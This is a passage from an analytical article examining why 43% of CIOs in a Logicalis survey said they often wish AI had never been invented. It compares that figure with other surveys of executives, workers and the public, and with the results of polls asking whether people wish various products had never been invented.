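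### Letting off steam

There may also be very little to explain. Agreeing with a survey statement commits a respondent to nothing, and many people complain about tools they depend on. On this view, the 43% describes how respondents feel on a bad day, while the 94% describes what their companies do.

The social media experiments help show whether such wishes mean anything. After asking about money, Bursztyn and colleagues asked students whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, a question much like the one about AI. Students who said yes were also much more willing to give up money to have everyone leave the platform. The students were selective about what they wished away, since only about one in twenty users of navigation apps seem to have preferred a world without them.

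The share of people who express such a wish is a less reliable guide. Among TikTok users, 33% preferred a world without it, but 60% would have paid for everyone at their university to leave for four weeks. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without it and 46% would have paid. The first question was about the whole world permanently and the second about one campus temporarily, but the gaps still suggest that the 43% could be well above or well below the share of CIOs who would give up something to be rid of AI.

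The students were also speaking as consumers about their own free time, whereas CIOs work with many systems that somebody else chose and may routinely complain about them. Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether 43% is high. The result would be much less interesting if 40% of the same CIOs often wished that email had never been invented.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation leads to different expectations about who wishes AI away and what would change their minds.

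| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Chief executives share the wish; CIOs would accept a ban that bound their rivals but would not give up AI alone | Ask about giving up AI alone, then about every competitor giving it up too |
| Responsibility without control | CIOs make the wish more often than chief executives or heads of sales, especially if other departments own the AI | Put the same statement to other executives; compare CIOs by who owns the AI they answer for |
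| Costs before returns | The wish fades as projects start to pay | Ask the same people every year and record what their projects earned |
| Grumbling | Many who make the wish are also glad that AI exists, and wish other technologies away as often | Add the opposite statement and the same question about email or cloud computing |

Vanson Bourne could run some of these tests on the answers it already has, by comparing respondents who have the final say on AI with those who don't, and respondents who see value in it with those who don't. The other tests would need new questions. The most useful pair would ask whether a company would give up AI on its own, and whether it would do so if its competitors did too. This is the only test in the table that distinguishes a company that uses AI only because its competitors do from one that is glad to have it.

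No one has asked the CIOs why they wish AI had never been invented, but responsibility without control is the most plausible reason because it is the only one of the four that applies to CIOs in particular. It does not explain why their companies want more AI, but competition and the hope of later returns do, whatever the CIOs wish. It is hard to rule out that any individual respondent was just grumbling, but the students' answers about money are a reason not to dismiss all 430 that way.

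## Do other surveys find the same regret?

No other published survey appears to have asked people whether they wish AI had never been invented. The closest is a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI if they could. Several surveys of CIOs have produced headlines about regret, but those CIOs regretted particular purchases or doubted that AI was paying off.

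Wishing AI had never been invented, as 43% of CIOs in the Logicalis survey often did, is different from regretting a purchase or doubting its returns. Suppose a CIO spends $1 million on a customer-service chatbot. If it doesn't connect to the customer database, she may wish she had bought a rival product, but she may well spend her next million on AI too. If the chatbot works but she can't show that it saves any money, she has doubts about returns. She may also wish that nobody had ever invented AI, even though her chatbot works and pays for itself.

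### Regret over a purchase

The survey that looks most similar to Logicalis's was carried out by Harris, an American polling firm, for Dataiku, which sells a platform for building AI systems. Channel Dive reports that nearly three in four of the 600 CIOs surveyed worldwide regretted a major decision about an AI vendor or platform in the previous 18 months. ABA Journal's *Company execs who don't deliver on AI may face job risks* puts the share who regretted at least one such decision at 74%. Neither article dates the interviews, but Dataiku published the results in the first half of 2026.

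Counting anyone with at least one regret produces a high figure even if most decisions turn out well. If a CIO makes five such decisions, each with an independent 24% chance of going wrong, the chance of regretting at least one is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. The 74% could therefore arise even if CIOs were content with about three-quarters of what they bought. Regretting a vendor also implies that a better choice was available, which is a useful message for Dataiku, a rival vendor.

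In a survey published in September by GFT (2026), a technology services company, 84% of CIOs and chief technology officers said that limitations in their older systems had caused their organisation to cancel an AI pilot or project. Wakefield Research conducted the survey online between 11 and 31 August 2026, with 945 respondents in 19 countries at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

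The GFT survey is weak evidence of regret about AI. Respondents blamed their old computer systems, which GFT helps companies replace. A company that ran 20 trials and dropped one would count towards the 84%, and a trial that reveals a problem at little expense has been useful. The respondents also seem to want different AI more than they want less AI. When asked about possible government restrictions on access to AI, 99% said these made it more important not to depend on a single provider, and 42% were leaning towards building their own AI infrastructure instead of buying it.

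### Doubt about returns

In a Gartner survey of 2,002 CIOs and technology executives between May and July 2026, 13% of CIOs reported significant or transformational value from AI. Three weeks after that figure appeared, Martins (2026), in *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI*, reported a Gartner finding that 58% of executives had seen a positive return on their investment. The two figures can both be true, because a project can earn slightly more than it costs without producing significant value.

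According to Gibson, 51% of CIOs expected AI to increase the total cost of owning their technology, and 58% reported more pressure to cut costs with AI. Daryl Plummer, a Gartner analyst, told a conference in Barcelona that companies were spending 18 times as much on AI as two years earlier, and that one project in five succeeds.

Plummer explained Gartner's advice to "apply the brakes" as a way to move quickly and safely rather than a call to stop: "We put brakes on cars so they can go fast safely." His examples were stricter policies on the use of data and limits on which models staff can use. Gartner also recommends that companies decide in advance when to abandon a project. Only 31% of CIOs had such rules for pilots, and only 17% had them for systems already in use. Organisations with these rules were more than twice as likely to be among those Gartner rates as getting the best results,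 though well-run companies are probably more likely both to set such rules and to get good results.

Doubts about returns have not stopped companies from spending on AI. *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* (Gross, 2026) describes another Gartner survey, conducted between January and April 2026, of more than 1,300 leaders at organisations with over $50 million in revenue. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units, yet 85% of technology leaders planned to invest more the following year. Logicalis reported the same combination of appetite and disappointment. Unlike Logicalis, Gartner has no managed services to sell, although it does sell advice to CIOs.

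GFT's finding that 89% of respondents worried about AI investment outgrowing its value is harder to interpret. The question was about *global* investment, so it measures fear of a bubble as much as disappointment with AI at work, and a CIO whose own projects are doing well could agree.

A small South African survey allows a rough comparison between doubts about returns and worries about security. *CIOs under pressure to prove AI's business value* (Moyo, 2026) reports preliminary answers from 108 CIOs, collected between mid-September and mid-October 2026. Asked for their biggest concern about deploying AI agents, 19% chose the lack of a clear business case, 18% ethical and compliance risks, 16% security vulnerabilities and 13% costs and returns. The gap between 19% and 16% is about three people, so the order means little. But security clearly did not dominate, even though the technical case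 for worrying about it is strongest for AI agents.

### Answering for systems they don't control

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) measures loss of control more than regret or returns. The institute and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 CIOs, CTOs and other senior technology leaders in 33 countries and territories in the first quarter of 2026, a few months after Vanson Bourne's interviews. Two-thirds said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control, 77% said AI adoption was outpacing governance in their organisations, and 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track.

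These results strengthen the explanation that CIOs wish AI had never been invented because they are responsible for it without controlling it. Logicalis gave no equivalent of IBM's two-thirds figure. CIOs were also under pressure from above, as 80% had orders from the chief executive to transform the business. Only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of AI agents they expected within a year, so at least 69% had the orders without feeling fully prepared.

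The other surveys of technology leaders had similar results. In the Dataiku survey, 62% said their chief executive had questioned or challenged their choices, and nearly a third had been asked to justify results from AI that they couldn't fully explain. Three-quarters thought their jobs would be at risk if AI didn't deliver measurable gains. In the GFT survey, 89% worried that they could lose their own jobs over a wrong workforce decision made while expanding AI.

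Afonso Eça, a board member at the Portuguese bank BPI, came close to the Logicalis wish in an interview for the IBM study. He compared introducing AI to replacing both engines of a plane in mid-flight without turbulence, and said, "No one would choose to pilot that plane." He was complaining about having to make the change at full speed and did not suggest that AI should never have been invented. None of these surveys is reported to have asked respondents whether they wished that, so the surveys can show that CIOs are under strain but not that the strain produces the wish.

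### Workers who avoid AI

Four days before Logicalis's April release, the business magazine Fortune said that 80% of white-collar workers "outright refuse" orders to adopt AI. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) drew on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. WalkMe sells tools that help staff use other software, so low use of AI is a problem it offers to solve.

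The figures in the article don't support its headline. Lichtenberg reports that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, and that another 33% had not used AI at all. He adds the two groups and calls the result roughly eight in ten, although the total is 87%. More importantly, he later writes that, according to WalkMe's report, the workers who have never used AI aren't resisting it. They have had the least training and support, and their employers have not reached them.

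The 54% would seem to include a worker who once wrote an email by hand because the company's chatbot was slow, as well as one who avoids AI on principle. Lichtenberg gives no figure for workers who refused a mandate, meaning they were told to use AI and disobeyed. The survey is better evidence of poor training and unreliable tools than of rebellion, and neither group necessarily wishes that AI did not exist.

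It also suggests that workers' attitudes may be a poor guide to those of CIOs. Only 9% of workers trusted AI with complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 61% of executives. CIOs are executives, so they may be much more comfortable with AI than the staff they give it to.

### What the public would undo

The YouGov result is the best match for the Logicalis finding. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could and 22% were undecided, which leaves about 36% who would keep it. Among people aged 18 to 24, 55% would get rid of it and 27% would not. TechRadar does not give the exact question, sample size or dates.

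YouGov's question seems narrower than Logicalis's because it covers only generative AI, so respondents could keep the systems that detect card fraud or read medical scans. But it also seems stronger, because "would get rid of" describes a choice and not just a wish.

In Logicalis's survey, 38% of British and Irish respondents often wished AI had never been invented. Given the small national sample and the differences in wording, that is not meaningfully different from YouGov's 42%, so the surveys don't show that people who manage IT in Britain are more hostile to AI than other people there. If the same is true in other countries, some of the 43% of CIOs may wish this for reasons unrelated to their job.

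Negative attitudes to AI can be much milder, as other British polls show. Between 16 and 22 April 2026, King's College London asked 2,000 people aged 16 and over how far they agreed with a series of statements about AI. It found that 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies, 41% were afraid of AI, and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. Yet 43% agreed that they would use AI in the future, and only 26% disagreed. At least 22% of respondents therefore would rather avoid AI but did not disagree that they would use it.

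The 48% appears to combine 22% who agreed strongly and 26% who agreed less strongly. If Logicalis used a similar scale and its 43% splits in the same proportions, only about 20% of its respondents agreed strongly.

People can deliberately use less AI without wishing it had never been invented. In a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, published by King's College London and the research programme Responsible AI UK, 42% limited how much AI they used, mainly because of concerns about privacy and security. Some of them were positive about AI.

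eWeek's *Gen Z vs. AI* describes a 2025 survey with a wish about the past. EduBirdie, a company that sells writing help to students, found that 39% of its young respondents wished they could have grown up without AI. This concerns their own childhood, though. Someone might wish they had learned to write essays without a chatbot and still be glad to have one at work. The experiments with parents of teenagers came closer to asking about a world without AI, but only about AI for students.

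The main American pollsters have asked about worry, harm and speed. Between 22 and 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. In response, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. People can be concerned about AI and still want it.

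The share of people who say AI is harmful depends heavily on the question. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten Americans told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good. But HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 55% of 1,397 adults polled by Quinnipiac University in March 2026 thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The gap is probably there because Gallup has offered a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The Logicalis survey may not have offered a comparable option for respondents with mixed feelings.

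Quinnipiac's results also show that some of the general public use AI despite disliking it. Only 27% of respondents had never used AI. If the other 73% all had, at least 28% of American adults have used AI and expect it to do more harm than good. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports similar results from a Pew survey of 5,119 adults: 49% used chatbots and 40% thought AI would harm society, though the two groups need not overlap.

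Many more people think AI is developing too fast than want to be rid of it. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The month before, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summed up its own poll by saying that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, so a majority saying AI is developing too fast isn't evidence that most people wish it didn't exist.

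Public opinion of AI has also worsened since Vanson Bourne did its interviews. In Gallup's survey, the share who see more harm than good from AI rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Gallup describes this as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes. In Quinnipiac's survey, the share rose from 44% to 55%. If IT leaders have followed the public, more than 43% might now say they often wish AI had never been invented.

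### Wishing other products away

A 2024 American survey gives some idea of how people usually answer when asked whether they wish something had never been invented. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University who campaigns against smartphones and social media in childhood, commissioned it with Harris. In a passage quoted in Willison (2025), Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch say they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,006 people aged 18 to 27 whether they wished each of various products "was never invented". The table combines the results reported in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) and Fortune.

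| Product | Wished it "was never invented" |
|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 50% |
| TikTok | 47% |
| Snapchat | 43% |
| Facebook | 37% |
| Instagram | 34% |
| Smartphones | 21% |
| Messaging apps | 19% |
| Netflix | 17% |
| YouTube | 15% |

The share for the internet itself was also below 20%. AI in the Logicalis survey is level with Snapchat, and far above the smartphone.

Young Americans were about three times as likely to wish X had never been invented as to wish the same of YouTube, which shows that the wording does not by itself push people into agreeing. But at least 15% wished even popular and fairly harmless products had never been invented, so some of Logicalis's 43% may be a background level that almost any technology would reach. If IT leaders have the same background level as young Americans, between 15% and 20%, roughly 23 to 28 of the 43 points reflect something particular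 to AI.

In *Gen Z Has Regrets*, Haidt and Johnson (2024) defend asking people whether they wish a product had never been invented as a way to measure its value. They argue that daily users rarely wish that bicycles or hairbrushes didn't exist, but that regret is common with addictive products such as cigarettes. AI at work doesn't fit either case well, because few CIOs use it compulsively and most didn't choose it as freely as people choose a bicycle. The comparison with cigarettes also depends on who answers. People who never use the social network X lose nothing by wishing it had never been invented, and the published results don't separate users from non-users.

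The surveys also differ in other ways that limit the comparison. Harris asked about a list of products, which encourages people to rank them, while Vanson Bourne seems to have asked about AI alone and perhaps reminded respondents of its challenges first. The word "often" should lower the Logicalis figure, because it excludes people who only occasionally wish AI had never been invented. The young Americans were judging apps they use in their free time.

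A survey question's wording can affect the answers more than the product it asks about. In EduBirdie's survey, 45% of young people said life was better before the internet, more than twice the share in Haidt's survey who wished the internet had never been invented. The samples differ, but much of the gap must arise because people can feel nostalgic without giving anything up, while a world without the internet would also be without maps, music and messages.

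A follow-up survey of parents illustrates the difference between regretting a purchase and wishing a technology had never been invented. The Harris Poll found that 39% of parents who had given their child a smartphone wished they hadn't, but felt they had to because so many of the child's friends had one. Among the young adults in the earlier survey, only 21% wished that smartphones had never been invented. The two groups may differ for many reasons, but a parent can think 11 is too young for a phone without wishing that phones didn't exist.

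### The same number for different things

Several of these surveys produced 42% or 43%, which makes them look more alike than they are.

| Share | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | Business and IT professionals worldwide | Often wish AI had never been invented |
| 43% | Americans aged 18 to 27 | Wish Snapchat had never been invented |
| 43% | British people aged 16 and over | Will use AI in the future |
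| 42% | British adults | Would get rid of generative AI if they could |
| 42% | British adults | Deliberately limit their use of AI |
| 42% | CIOs and CTOs at large companies | Lean towards building AI infrastructure themselves |

Only YouGov's 42% directly supports the Logicalis figure, and YouGov surveyed the public in just one country. The Dataiku and WalkMe results merely sound similar, because a CIO can regret choosing a supplier, and a worker can avoid a bad tool, without having a view on whether AI should exist.

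The surveys of technology leaders match Logicalis's findings about CIOs' working conditions. Gartner found that companies were spending more but few saw large returns, and IBM found that governance was falling behind adoption. Because different research firms reached these findings by asking different people, they are better supported than the 43%, which rests on one question that nobody has repeated. Harris would be well placed to repeat it because it asked young Americans the "never invented" question in 2024 and has since surveyed 600 CIOs about AI. The published accounts of its CIO survey include no such question.
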